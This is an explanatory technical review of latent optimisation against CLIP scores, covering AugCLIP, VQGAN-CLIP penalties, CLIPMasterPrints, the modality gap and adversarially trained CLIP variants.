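Here a is a random alteration and E is the average over all the alterations the program might draw. In practice the program draws a batch of them at each step. Liu and colleagues change the image's colours, shift it, resize it and blank out a patch. Each alteration affected the pictures differently, and using all four together gave the best-looking results.

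They argue that a change to the image now has to fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions will fail once the image shifts by a few pixels. A cat is still a cat when it is smaller, bluer or further to the left, and CLIP's training images also varied in these ways, so averaging should do little to change what the score measures.

This can change the ranking. In a made-up example with eight altered copies, the original dog scores 0.18 against "a photo of a cat" and a real cat scores 0.27.

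| Image | Plain CLIP score | Scores of the eight copies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | 0.18 | 0.18 in all eight | 0.18 |
| Dog with a fragile pattern | 0.30 | 0.30 in one, 0.18 in seven | 0.195 |
| Real cat | 0.27 | 0.27 in all eight | 0.27 |
| Dog with a sturdy pattern | 0.30 | 0.30 in seven, 0.18 in one | 0.285 |

Both altered dogs beat the cat on the plain score, but the fragile dog falls far below the cat when scores are averaged. Averaging also explains why Liu and colleagues found that raising AugCLIP raised the plain score by a similar amount, while raising the plain score did not raise AugCLIP as much. Going from dog to cat raises the score of every copy, including the unaltered one, whereas adding the fragile pattern raises the plain score by 0.12 but the average by only 0.015.

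Averaging helps the search as well as the ranking. The gradient of AugCLIP is the average of the copies' gradients, so directions that help one copy and hurt another cancel out. If the parts of the gradient that differ between copies were independent, averaging over 128 copies would shrink them by a factor of √128, or about 11, and leave the shared part at full size. The copies overlap a good deal, so the actual factor is smaller.

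### What averaging leaves in place

The last row of the table shows the weakness of AugCLIP. A dog image still outscores the cat if its adversarial pattern survives the random alterations, and attackers already knew how to make such patterns. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the camera angle changes. Its remedy, Expectation Over Transformation, maximises the average success over random rotations, shifts and added noise, drawing new ones at every step. Maximising AugCLIP follows the same procedure, apart from the choice of alterations.

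There is also direct evidence that random alterations are a poor defence against an attacker who accounts for them. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studies networks that label every pixel of a photograph. Randomly transforming the input seemed to protect these networks, but the protection disappeared when the attack averaged its gradient over just ten random transformations.

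Liu and colleagues report that AugCLIP resists FGSM, but FGSM takes only one step. Many steps with averaged gradients would be a harder test, and latent optimisation of AugCLIP takes a thousand. The generator limits this optimisation, because an adversarial pattern that survives augmentation must also be one that some latent code can produce. It is therefore plausible that averaging makes adversarial points rarer and pushes them further from the start, which would be enough to explain the white cat result. But this doesn't show that a high AugCLIP score can be trusted however long the optimisation runs.

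AugCLIP also doesn't measure realism. For "An elephant on top of a roof", Liu and colleagues optimised two BigGAN images together, with one pasted into the other. When they optimised for AugCLIP alone, there was a visible seam around the pasted part. They then added a second objective, that the pasted part should resemble the background it covers. The seam went away and the AugCLIP score stayed about the same, so the seam had barely lowered it.

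### Ten thousand starting codes

Even with AugCLIP, a run can get stuck, so FuseDream chooses its starting point with some care:

1. The program draws 10,000 random codes. Each has Gaussian noise for BigGAN's noise vector and, for its class vector, the learned vector of a random ImageNet category.
2. It scores all 10,000 images with AugCLIP and keeps the best k, where k is at most 15.
3. It writes the code as a weighted sum, z = w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k, with every weight starting at 1/k.
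4. It runs 1,000 rounds of gradient ascent on the weights and the k codes together.

Adjusting one weight in the sum moves the whole code a long way towards or away from one of the chosen pictures. This can carry the search past a local maximum where it would have stopped if it had made only small changes to individual numbers. The weighted sum doesn't let the generator draw anything new, since any code it can express was already available.

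With this start, much of the increase in CLIP score comes from selecting among ordinary samples. This is comparatively safe, because 10,000 random draws are unlikely to include a very rare bad code. Gradient ascent then doesn't need to move the code as far.

The result depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. When Liu and colleagues drew the class vector from a Gaussian too, instead of using one that BigGAN had learned, the images were still noise after the full optimisation. The search never reached the region where BigGAN generates recognisable images.

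FuseDream starts its search from the average of k independent Gaussian vectors, which is only about 1/√k as long as one of them. With k = 5, the search begins less than halfway out to the shell where BigGAN's normal noise vectors lie. This doesn't seem to make the images worse, which suggests that BigGAN works well with short noise vectors even though they were rare in its training.

It is hard to say how much each part of FuseDream contributes. The dog-to-cat comparison isolates the effect of the score, because nothing else changed. FuseDream as a whole also does well on standard measures for COCO captions, but those results combine the new score, the 10,000 starts and the weighted sum. The paper's galleries call for some caution too. One shows 36 images from 50 runs, chosen by their AugCLIP scores, so runs with low scores would not appear, and bad images with high scores might.

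### Crops and a penalty in VQGAN-CLIP

Crowson and colleagues were already averaging over altered copies of the image before FuseDream appeared, mainly to steady the gradient. They knew a random crop might cut out the object named in the prompt, but saw no problems from this in practice.

Crowson and colleagues use sample pictures to show what individual alterations do. Shifting and tilting the copies reduced clutter and stopped the same object from appearing several times. Changing the perspective made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and adding noise separated the subject from its background. The argument about fragile pixel patterns gives no reason to expect these improvements in composition, so averaging evidently does more than block adversarial patterns.

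The patches of unwanted texture that remained called for a second remedy, a penalty on the code:

loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) Σ zᵢ²

L_CLIP is a distance based on the angle between the image's vector and the text's, N is the number of entries in the code, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which weakens during the run. The penalty penalises large entries more than small ones, so an entry shrinks towards zero unless it improves the match enough to stay large. Crowson and colleagues compared results with and without the penalty on four prompts and describe the images made without it as muddled.

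Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, borrowed both remedies for their work with StyleGAN, a family of GANs that passes the Gaussian code z through a "mapping network" to get a second code, w, and then generates the image from w. Their program searches for a collection of images that all match one text, such as a celebrity's name, but differ in age and hair length. They report that it could reach high CLIP scores by leaving the range of codes that StyleGAN was trained on. All their gradient-free search methods eventually left that range and produced poor images. This kind of drift can therefore happen without a gradient, though a search that also aims for variety is more likely to leave the range.

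The setup for producing better pictures used the newer StyleGAN2, averaged the score over 32 crops, penalised codes outside the normal range, started from the best of 512 random codes and searched 9,216 numbers instead of 512. These changes were all made together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The penalty also didn't always keep codes within the normal range. With two gradient-free methods, the codes moved so far outside it that the penalty outweighed all the gains and made the overall scores negative.

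### Keeping images realistic on long moves

A penalty on the whole latent code treats every direction alike, but images may stay realistic after a long move in one direction and lose realism after a short move in another. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (Harada, Aihara and Sakai, 2023) derives the safe distance in each direction from StyleGAN's mapping network, with no further training.

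Write the mapping network as w = M(z), and let J be its Jacobian, the table of how much each entry of w changes when each entry of z changes. A singular value decomposition of J gives a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of w, each with a number σᵢ. If σᵢ is large, ordinary variation in z spreads w widely along uᵢ, so the generator has had plenty of practice there. If σᵢ is close to zero, w hardly ever varies in that direction. They therefore limit each step to

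−ασᵢ ≤ (movement along uᵢ) ≤ ασᵢ

usually with α = 1. Suppose the optimiser calls for a move of 2 along each of two directions, with σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 0.1. The program allows the whole 2 along the first and cuts the other to 0.1. It then converts the shortened step into a change of z and runs the mapping network again, so w is always something that the network can produce. The limits are recalculated at every step, which lets the code travel a long way in total.

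The test started from 1,000 random codes, each with a random direction to travel in, and took 500 large steps from each. Realism was measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. Moving in a straight line or at random ruined the images, but they stayed realistic with the limits in place. An earlier method that follows one direction uᵢ at a time kept the images equally realistic but progressed more slowly towards the target. The results were similar for six combinations of generator and training data. With α = 2, FID got worse for about 50 steps and then recovered, so the method can apparently correct for overshooting.

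Harada and colleagues also tested the limited version of gradient descent on real optimisation problems. They pushed landscapes towards the highest rating that a network that predicts aesthetic ratings had given any picture in the training set, and cats towards CLIP's vector for "a photo of a black cat". With ordinary gradient descent, the landscapes gradually became less realistic. The limited version kept images realistic in both tasks, even with a learning rate five times as high for the landscapes and fifty times as high for the cats. The evidence is sample images, but some were randomly selected, which makes them more informative than FuseDream's galleries.

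The method can't improve the generator itself. StyleGAN sometimes produces a broken image from a normal latent code, and some of the paper's results were unrealistic. The method also needs a generator with a mapping network, which BigGAN and VQGAN don't have. More importantly, it only keeps images realistic, so it would not have turned the dog into a cat.

### What happens when the generator can change

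All of these experiments keep the generator's weights fixed. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts the weights to turn, for example, a generator of dogs into a generator of cats without showing it any pictures of cats.

When they trained the generator only to raise the CLIP score of its images with the target text, the results were adversarial. It learned to add pixel-level patterns that raised the score, and its images eventually collapsed towards a single region of CLIP's space. They report that the plain score gave no meaningful results for any kind of image or change they tried. Their explanation is that a frozen generator favours realistic images, and making it trainable removes that constraint. This fits with Liu and colleagues' dog image, which fooled CLIP but kept looking like a photograph.

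Gal and colleagues replaced the plain score with a comparison of directions. They kept a frozen copy of the original generator and gave both copies the same code w:

ΔT = (vector for "cat") − (vector for "dog")

ΔI = (vector for the trained generator's image) − (vector for the frozen generator's image)

loss = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

The loss is zero when every image has moved in the direction that leads from "dog" to "cat". Subtracting text from text and image from image also cancels any constant offset between text and image vectors, so the modality gap matters less. If the generator drew the same cat every time, the moves from different dogs would point in different directions and could not all match ΔT. A pattern that fools CLIP would also have to work for every latent code that training might draw, not just for one image. AugCLIP relies on the same idea, but uses different views of one image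 rather than different images.

As with AugCLIP, exploiting the loss becomes harder but remains possible. A single faint texture that shifted every image's vector in the right direction would satisfy the loss. As a further safeguard, Gal and colleagues briefly optimise some latent codes before each training step, with the weights frozen, and then train only the layers whose codes changed most. In a comparison with 1,200 responses from 218 people, the resulting cat images beat those from most generators trained on five or ten real photographs.

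## Adversarial search: single images that outscore real photographs

Liu and colleagues wanted an image of a cat but ran into a high-scoring image of a dog. Freiberger and colleagues searched for such mismatches deliberately, in work released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They tested whether a single meaningless image could outscore real pictures on many captions at once, and found that it could. Their figures are the clearest measure of how far a CLIP score can rise without the image matching the text. They call the images CLIPMasterPrints, after artificial fingerprints that match the prints of many people.

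### The objective

Given captions c₁ to cₙ, the search looks for the image x with the highest value of

minₖ s(x, cₖ)

so an image counts for only as much as its worst match. An image that scores 0.40 with nine captions and 0.10 with a tenth has an average of 0.37, but here it counts as 0.10.

The captions were the titles of the ten famous paintings, with the painters' names, and no genuine picture should match all ten. Freiberger and colleagues chose famous paintings because CLIP had probably seen them in training and seldom confuses them, so each painting's score with its own title is hard for another image to beat.

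A high score on all ten is possible only if the titles' vectors point in broadly similar directions. The lowest of n scores cannot exceed their average, and the average is highest when the image's vector points at the middle of the captions. The ceiling is therefore

√( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

where ρ is the average cosine between two different captions. If the captions were all at right angles (ρ = 0), the ceiling for ten of them would be 0.32, about what a painting gets with its own title. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average cosine of 0.51 between captions of everyday photographs in CLIP's text network. With that value the ceiling is 0.75, which leaves a lot of room above real pictures if any image can get there.

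### Three searches

Two of the searches follow the gradient. One changes the pixels freely. The other starts from a real image and limits how far each pixel value may move. The third is the only one that uses a generator, the decoder of Stable Diffusion, and it needs no gradient. It relies on an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, from the same family of methods that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used with StyleGAN:

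1. The program draws about 31 latent codes from a Gaussian distribution around its current best guess.
2. The decoder turns each code into an image, and CLIP scores the image with all ten titles. The lowest score becomes the code's score.
3. The program moves the centre of the distribution towards the best codes and stretches it along directions that have led to improvement.
4. It repeats this for 18,000 rounds, which comes to about 558,000 images.

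| Image | Score | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Real painting, own title | about 0.3 | The painting |
| Evolved latent code, all ten titles | about 0.33 | A grainy, high-contrast pattern |
| Altered real image, all ten titles | about 0.46 | A natural-looking image with some artifacts |
| Freely changed pixels, all ten titles | about 0.54 | Something close to static |

The evolved image scores as high as the best of the paintings, and the other two score far higher. Noise scores about 0.15, and the gap between the pixel image and a real painting is larger than the gap between that painting and noise.

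These scores depend on the whole image. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred a square covering about 5% of a CLIPMasterPrint, the score dropped by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the square was. The paintings' scores changed less, and the change depended on which part was blurred. The evolved image's score dropped least of the three, which the researchers attributed to its coarser pattern. Averaging over altered copies, as AugCLIP does, would therefore lower these images' scores. But the searches were not set up to find images that still score well when altered, and even a drop of 0.2 would leave the pixel image at 0.34, still above the paintings.

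### Why the latent search scores lowest

The decoder is probably the main reason. It cannot produce most combinations of pixel changes, whatever values the code's 7,056 numbers take, so the latent search misses many of the faint patterns that the pixel search can use.

Each round of evolution also provides much less information than a gradient does, because it gives only a ranking of 31 images, while a gradient gives a slope for every number in the code. To find the best shape for its distribution, CMA-ES would have to estimate about 25 million separate entries in a covariance matrix from 558,000 scored images.

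In the 2023 version of the study, Freiberger and colleagues also ran a gradient search through the same decoder for a different set of captions, with 14 codes and 50,000 steps. It did slightly worse than evolution, although it took about as long and used more memory. So the lack of a gradient doesn't seem to be what held evolution back, though a better-tuned gradient search might have done better.

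Stable Diffusion's decoder still produced an unrecognisable image, whereas BigGAN gave Liu and colleagues a normal-looking dog. A GAN's code describes a whole picture, and GAN training favours pictures that look real as a whole. Stable Diffusion's code is a 42 by 42 grid, with four numbers for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and its decoder, like VQGAN's, can draw almost any patch next to any other. The diffusion model normally produces codes whose patches belong together, but Freiberger and colleagues did not run it.

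The result is therefore weak evidence about GANs. A GAN probably wouldn't have produced the grainy pattern, but it might still have produced a realistic picture with a misleading score.

### From 25 categories to 975 more

A second evolutionary run, using the names of 25 random ImageNet categories as captions, shows how widely one image can outscore real photographs. The images were smaller, each with a code of 3,136 numbers, and the search ran for 50,000 rounds of about 28 candidates each.

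The resulting image outscored 97.92% of ImageNet's real test photographs in those categories, or 1,224 of 1,250, with 50 photographs per category. In each comparison, the image and the photograph were both scored against the name of the photograph's category. The image outscored every photograph in 20 of the 25 categories. The five exceptions included the Bernese mountain dog and the Christmas stocking.

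The image also outscored about 74% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, whose names the search had never used. Freiberger and colleagues suggest this is because many ImageNet categories are related, so an image that matches one dog breed will match others.

A simpler explanation may be that all captions lie in one region of CLIP's space, so an image vector near the middle of that region is fairly close to every caption, related or not. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested this idea with ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other data in one space. Two random captions in ImageBind have an average cosine of 0.219. By the ceiling formula with a very large n, the centre of the captions should have an average cosine of √0.219, or 0.47, with them. They measured 0.454, whereas real photographs averaged 0.311 with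 their own captions.

Zhang and colleagues then altered an ordinary photograph slightly so that its vector moved towards the centre of 100 captions. Its average score with captions in general was 0.392. In a collection of 5,000 photographs, it ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the best unaltered photograph ranked first for 102. A hundred captions were enough to locate the centre for all 25,000, which suggests that the 975 categories didn't need to be closely related to the 25 either.

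The search still works with more captions. Freiberger and colleagues used the altered-image method to target up to 1,000 ImageNet categories at once. Scores fell as the number of categories grew, but even the images that targeted all 1,000 scored about as high as most real photographs, or higher.

### The modality gap

Images can score higher than real photographs because of the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. CLIP scales all its vectors to length 1, so they lie on a sphere. For 5,000 photographs and their captions, Liang and colleagues found that the centre of the image vectors was 0.82 away from the centre of the text vectors.

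"Mind the Gap" traces the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to two causes. Even before training, each encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the two cones differ because the encoders start with different random weights. Training then keeps the cones apart. In a CLIP model trained from a normal start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When the two cones were lined up before training, it still grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

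Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds that a gap emerges even when there is none at the start, and argues that this happens mainly because images contain far more information than their captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training stops acting on the gap. If all images share one position along some direction and all texts share another, moving the two groups closer together changes every image–text distance in the same way, so the gradient in that direction vanishes. This is the geometric equivalent of adding a constant to every score, which leaves CLIP's loss unchanged. *On the modality gap and the contrastive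 loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the various explanations and concludes that the mechanism is still not understood.

Freiberger and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't depend on the cause. Real photographs seem unable to score much above 0.35 because their vectors stay in the image region. An image unlike any photograph might have a vector outside that region, closer to the texts, and so outscore every real photograph on many captions at once.

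### Testing the hypothesis by shifting the vectors

If the gap leaves the room, narrowing it should make the search harder. With Δ for the centre of the image vectors minus the centre of the text vectors, Freiberger and colleagues moved every vector towards the other group:

image vector: x′ = x − λΔ

text vector: t′ = t + λΔ

They set λ to 0.25, which closes half of the gap, because this largely preserved CLIP's accuracy on real photographs. They then measured how many real photographs in the 25 categories their evolved images outscored.

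| CLIP version used in the search | Photographs beaten on ordinary CLIP | Photographs beaten on shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 1.3% |
| Shifted | 48.5% | 38.6% |

The other searches gave similar results. Images found using ordinary CLIP outscored only 1 to 3% of photographs after the shift, but new searches using the shifted version still found images that outscored 39 to 63%.

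A formula in Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, helps explain why the old images failed. Before the vectors are scaled back to length 1, the new score is

x′ · t′ = x · t + λ(x · Δ) − λ(t · Δ) − λ²‖Δ‖²

For a given text, the last two terms are the same for every image. The term λ(x · Δ) raises the score of images whose vectors lie far to the image side. With a gap of 0.82, a searched image halfway between the two centres would lose 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.82² = 0.084 relative to a typical photograph. That is a large loss, since the evolved image scored only about 0.30 on its 25 category names.

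The shift hardly affects real photographs. Sawai and Zhou (2026) found in *GapAttack* that the photographs' positions along the gap direction have a standard deviation of only about 5% of the distance between the centres. With so little spread, the shift typically changes the photographs' scores relative to one another by less than 0.01.

Almost any change to a scorer might lower the scores of images fitted closely to it, so the failure of the old images is fairly weak evidence that the gap was responsible. A shift of the same size in an unrelated direction would be a useful control. The new searches are a better test because they could adapt to the shifted vectors. Evolutionary search still beat only 38.6% of photographs, down from 97.9%, so the gap seems to account for a good part of the problem.

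On this evidence, it doesn't explain the whole problem. CLIP still makes a serious error when it scores an unrecognisable image above 39% of correct photographs. The remaining half of the gap may have made this possible, or CLIP may have other flaws unrelated to the gap, such as a reliance on faint predictive patterns. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Would closing the whole gap help?

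Closing the rest of the gap in the same way would make the scorer less accurate. Sato and colleagues tested progressively larger shifts on ten image-classification datasets. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as CLIP assigned too many images to a few categories. This happened because the term t · Δ differs between category names, so large shifts favour some names over others.

Chowers and colleagues avoid this problem by removing from the shift any direction in which the texts differ from each other. They prove that the resulting shift never changes which caption is nearest to an image. They also prove, under some assumptions, that it makes the nearest caption less likely to change when random noise disturbs the text vectors. Experiments with several models support this, and also show gains when the vectors are rounded or the text is reworded.

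But random noise is a much weaker test than a search, because a low average error doesn't rule out a large worst-case error. The guarantee also applies to choosing a caption for a given image, whereas latent optimisation chooses an image for a given caption. These results justify trying the method against a search, but they don't show that it would work.

It is also not obvious that a scorer should have no gap. Liang and colleagues took no position, but found that widening the gap slightly improved accuracy on some tasks. Freiberger and colleagues argue that designers should reduce it.

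### Other models and the mirror case

The 2024 revision also covers SigLIP and BLIP, two later image–text models. SigLIP is relevant to the theory because its loss is calculated for each image–caption pair separately, whereas CLIP's compares all the pairs in a batch. But SigLIP also learns an offset that it adds to every score, so its loss, like CLIP's, doesn't fix the cosine of a good match. There is little reason to expect the change of loss alone to prevent images from outscoring real photographs.

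In Zhang and colleagues' tests of several other models, altered photographs came first for an average of 84% and 98% of captions with two versions of CLIP, and for 62% with AudioCLIP, which adds sound. They did much worse when the queries were also images. In a test with bird photographs, an altered image came first for only about 4 to 6% of queries with ImageBind and the better version of CLIP. Image vectors lie close together, so a real photograph is usually nearer to the query than an altered one can get. This supports the view that the separation between image and text vectors is a large part of the problem.

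The weakness also exists on the text side. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) describes a single text whose vector is close to those of many unrelated images.

### Retraining and detection

In the 2023 version, Freiberger and colleagues also tried to train CLIP to recognise the images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs and added one noise image and one evolved image to every batch, both labelled with a special "off-manifold" token. The evolutionary search continued alongside the training, one round per step, to keep the evolved image up to date. Afterwards, noise and the original evolved image scored well below real photographs, but a new search from scratch found an image that scored about as high as the average real photograph.

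The revision adds a detector that identifies altered images with 99.01% accuracy. This would be useful for checking images from a known kind of search, but a 1% error rate is high if almost all the images are genuine. If the detector errs equally often on genuine and altered images, it would flag about 9,900 out of a million untouched photographs. A search could also add the detector's output to its objective to find images that both CLIP and the detector accept. Such a search might well succeed, since in the retraining experiment CLIP learned to reject the old images but still accepted a new one.

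## Experiments that remove the generator or retrain the scorer

Latent optimisation combines a scorer, a generator and a search, and any of them could cause a bad image. To isolate the cause, researchers have removed the generator, so that the search changes the image directly, or retrained the scorer while keeping the search the same. Optimising against an unmodified CLIP can produce static or a recognisable scene, depending on how the image is represented. With a retrained CLIP, images can be recognisable even when the search is free to set every pixel.

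### Fooling images and feature visualisation

Image classifiers gave high scores to meaningless images long before CLIP. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms to find images that two classifiers labelled with high confidence. One recognised handwritten digits and the other recognised the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The search represented images in two ways. In the first, every pixel could change independently. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The second method could produce images that make sense to people. Visitors to a website had already used it to breed pictures that looked like real objects, and the ImageNet classifier often classified them correctly too.

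Restricting the search to images the small network could produce made misleading images easier to find, even though the network could also produce good ones. With independent pixels, the median confidence across the ImageNet categories was only 22% after 20,000 generations. With the small network, it reached 88% after 5,000, and people still couldn't recognise the images. Many contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, and repeating the fragment often raised the confidence slightly.

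Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as a separate category. They could still find new images that fooled the digit classifier, even after many rounds of retraining. The ImageNet classifier became much harder to fool, according to the summary in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015).

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to activate a chosen part of a network, so that researchers can see what that part responds to. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) note in *CLIPDraw* that such images often stop looking natural or fool the network. In response, researchers added "natural image priors", which are constraints that favour natural-looking images. A common choice was to search only among the images a GAN can make. The generator in latent optimisation therefore began as a fix for the same problem of images that stop looking real.

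### Changing CLIP's input directly

A week after CLIP's release in January 2021, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* attacked it by changing an image's pixels directly. CLIP sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories by finding the closest category name, and got 87% right. Fewer than 100 gradient steps were typically enough to give a wrong category more than 90% of the probability, while the photograph looked almost the same. The score only has to change slightly, because at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a name that leads each of the nine others by 0.044 gets more than 90% of the probability.

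The altered photographs also fooled CLIP when Fort reworded the categories. A photograph of an aeroplane altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and one altered to match "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was weaker with vague descriptions like this last one, but it still makes rewording the prompt a poor way to check whether an optimised image shows its subject.

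Frans and colleagues replaced the pixels with 256 coloured curves. Each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and an opacity, so a whole drawing takes at most 3,840 numbers, about half as many as the latent code that Freiberger and colleagues searched. The program adjusted the curves over 250 steps to raise the average CLIP score of eight randomly tilted and cropped copies of the drawing. The resulting drawings were recognisable.

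Without averaging over altered copies, the drawings scored well but were "nonsense when viewed by humans". When the program kept the averaging but optimised pixels directly instead of curves, it made interesting textures that didn't form coherent shapes. So neither the curves nor the averaging was enough alone. The evidence is a small set of sample pictures, though this is the only comparison in the paper whose examples Frans and colleagues didn't pick to illustrate a point.

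The number of curves also affects the drawing. With 16 curves, the Eiffel Tower is a few straight lines, because there is little room for texture. Later work shows that the optimiser can produce sensible images without being limited to fewer adjustable numbers, though this example might suggest otherwise.

### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP models with no generator. Their program stores the image as a stack of layers of different sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and combines them as

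image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ enlarge(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is the layer that is r pixels wide, "enlarge" stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values within range.

1. The program adds up the enlarged layers to get the image.
2. It makes 32 copies, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and adds random noise.
3. Three CLIP models score the copies against the text, and the program averages their gradients.
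4. The program adjusts all the layers at once.

A run takes 100 steps. In one example, optimising plain pixels produced an adversarial pattern. Using the altered copies and the extra CLIP models added some structure, and adding the stack of layers produced a natural-looking picture. The extra models helped only slightly, but the shifts and the noise were both necessary.

With every width from 1 to 224, the stack gives the optimiser about 11.3 million numbers to adjust, compared with the image's 150,528 pixel values. The method changes the direction in which the gradient moves the image, but it doesn't rule out bad images, because the largest layer could still produce static by itself.

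Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why this works, but a rough calculation explains part of it. In a layer r pixels wide, each number controls about (224/r)² pixels of the final image. Its slope is the sum of the slopes of those pixels, and changing it moves them all. A slow wave with one cycle across the image fits in nearly every layer, and each of those layers adds to its movement, while a fine wave with 100 cycles fits only in layers at least 200 pixels wide. Summed over the layers, and ignoring the tanh, one step moves the slow wave roughly a thousand times as far as the fine one for the same slope in the pixels. Adversarial patterns made of fine detail therefore hardly have time to develop in 100 steps.

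Fort and Whitaker also found that their images have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs, in which the power of a pattern falls with the square of its frequency. The same calculation predicts this balance if the pixel slopes are about equally large at every frequency. The balance may therefore come mostly from the stack of layers, so it is weak evidence that CLIP has learned what photographs look like.

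Image quality also varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The program tended to write the subject's name into the picture, which raises the CLIP score without showing the subject. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by subtracting a fraction of the image's CLIP score for the text "Optical Character Recognition".

### From coarse to fine

D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, represent the image as a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The program adjusts the weights of this network while CLIP stays fixed. The design spreads detail across the layers, with broad shapes in the early layers and fine texture in the later ones. The full method has four steps:

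1. The program searches a collection of captioned pictures for the caption closest to the prompt. It trains the small network to draw a blurred copy of that picture, while making sure that small changes to the weights don't ruin the result.
2. It rotates the prompt's vector towards the image region of CLIP's space, to allow for the modality gap. It works out the rotation from 256 similar captions and their pictures.
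3. It runs 400 rounds of optimisation on altered copies of the image. The learning rate is highest for the early layers at first, and the peak then moves to later layers.
4. Throughout, a second objective keeps the image's vector close to a weighted average of the vectors of several real pictures that match the prompt.

A plain version of the method starts from random weights and leaves out the rotation and the second objective. D'Orazio and colleagues used 10,000 COCO captions to compare this version and the full method with Direct Ascent Synthesis and CLIP-Inv, an earlier method that optimises pixels directly.

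| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inv | 140.1 | 0.61 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 0.23 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 0.37 |
| Implicit inversion, plain | 92.7 | 0.47 |
| Implicit inversion, full | 72.5 | 0.39 |

CLIP-Inv has by far the highest CLIP score, well above the 0.4 that real photographs rarely exceed, but a poor FID. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute the high score to overfitting to the text's vector. Their own method shows a similar trade-off, as adding the extra constraints lowers its CLIP score from 0.47 to 0.39 but makes the images more realistic. The same happens on a second set of captions. However, a low CLIP score doesn't guarantee realism, since Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model does worst on both measures.

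The plain version is better evidence about the search space, because the full version also draws on real pictures. The plain version's FID is still well below CLIP-Inv's. But both versions produce far less realistic images than trained generators such as GLIDE, a 2022 diffusion model with an FID of 12.2.

The coarse-to-fine schedule's contribution is less clear. In a test on 1,000 captions, removing the schedule raised FID from 107 to 185, and the sample images developed stripes early that never went away. However, two versions that the paper lists as lacking both the schedule and one other component have FIDs of only 111 and 120. The discussion treats them as though only the other component were missing, so the labels may be wrong.

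These results indicate that the search causes much of the problem, since a recognisable image with a high CLIP score existed and a search over plain pixels didn't find it. But the scorer also makes errors. It gave the poor images from CLIP-Inv a higher score than the better images from implicit inversion. A better search space avoids many of these errors but doesn't correct them.

### Training on the worst nearby image

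Adversarial training tries to correct the errors themselves. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over images x and their captions t. Adversarial training minimises

average over (x, t) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, t; θ) ]

The inner part searches for the change δ to an image that increases the loss most, subject to a size limit ε. The training program does this by gradient ascent, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. It repeats the search for every batch because the most damaging change depends on the current weights.

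Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training image with the worst loss within distance ε of it. In principle, training then penalises any faint pattern that raises the score near a training image. But the objective still averages over training images, so it doesn't constrain the score for images far from all of them.

Adversarial training also changes how the gradient looks when displayed as an image. An ordinary CLIP's gradient looks like noise, whereas a robust scorer's often shows outlines and colours related to the text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a faint texture of total size 1 and a cat's shape of size 30 both predict the caption "a cat", and that ε is 1.5. The inner search can erase the texture and add half as much of its opposite, so a scorer that relies on the texture will get the answer wrong. A change of the same size can weaken the shape by at most 5%. Training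 therefore reduces the texture's influence and keeps the shape's, so the gradient points towards changes that a person can see.

In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, adversarial training keeps the robustly useful features and discards the others. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, found that averaging CLIP's output over random noise also made its gradients more meaningful, though less so than adversarial training did.

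### CLIPAG

Ganz and Elad made CLIPAG, a robust version of CLIP ViT-B/32, by retraining only the image encoder. They limited the adversarial changes to a Euclidean length of 1.5 over the whole image, which is about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel value. They chose a much smaller limit than is usual in work on robustness because they wanted better gradients more than strong protection, and hoped it would do less damage to what CLIP had already learned.

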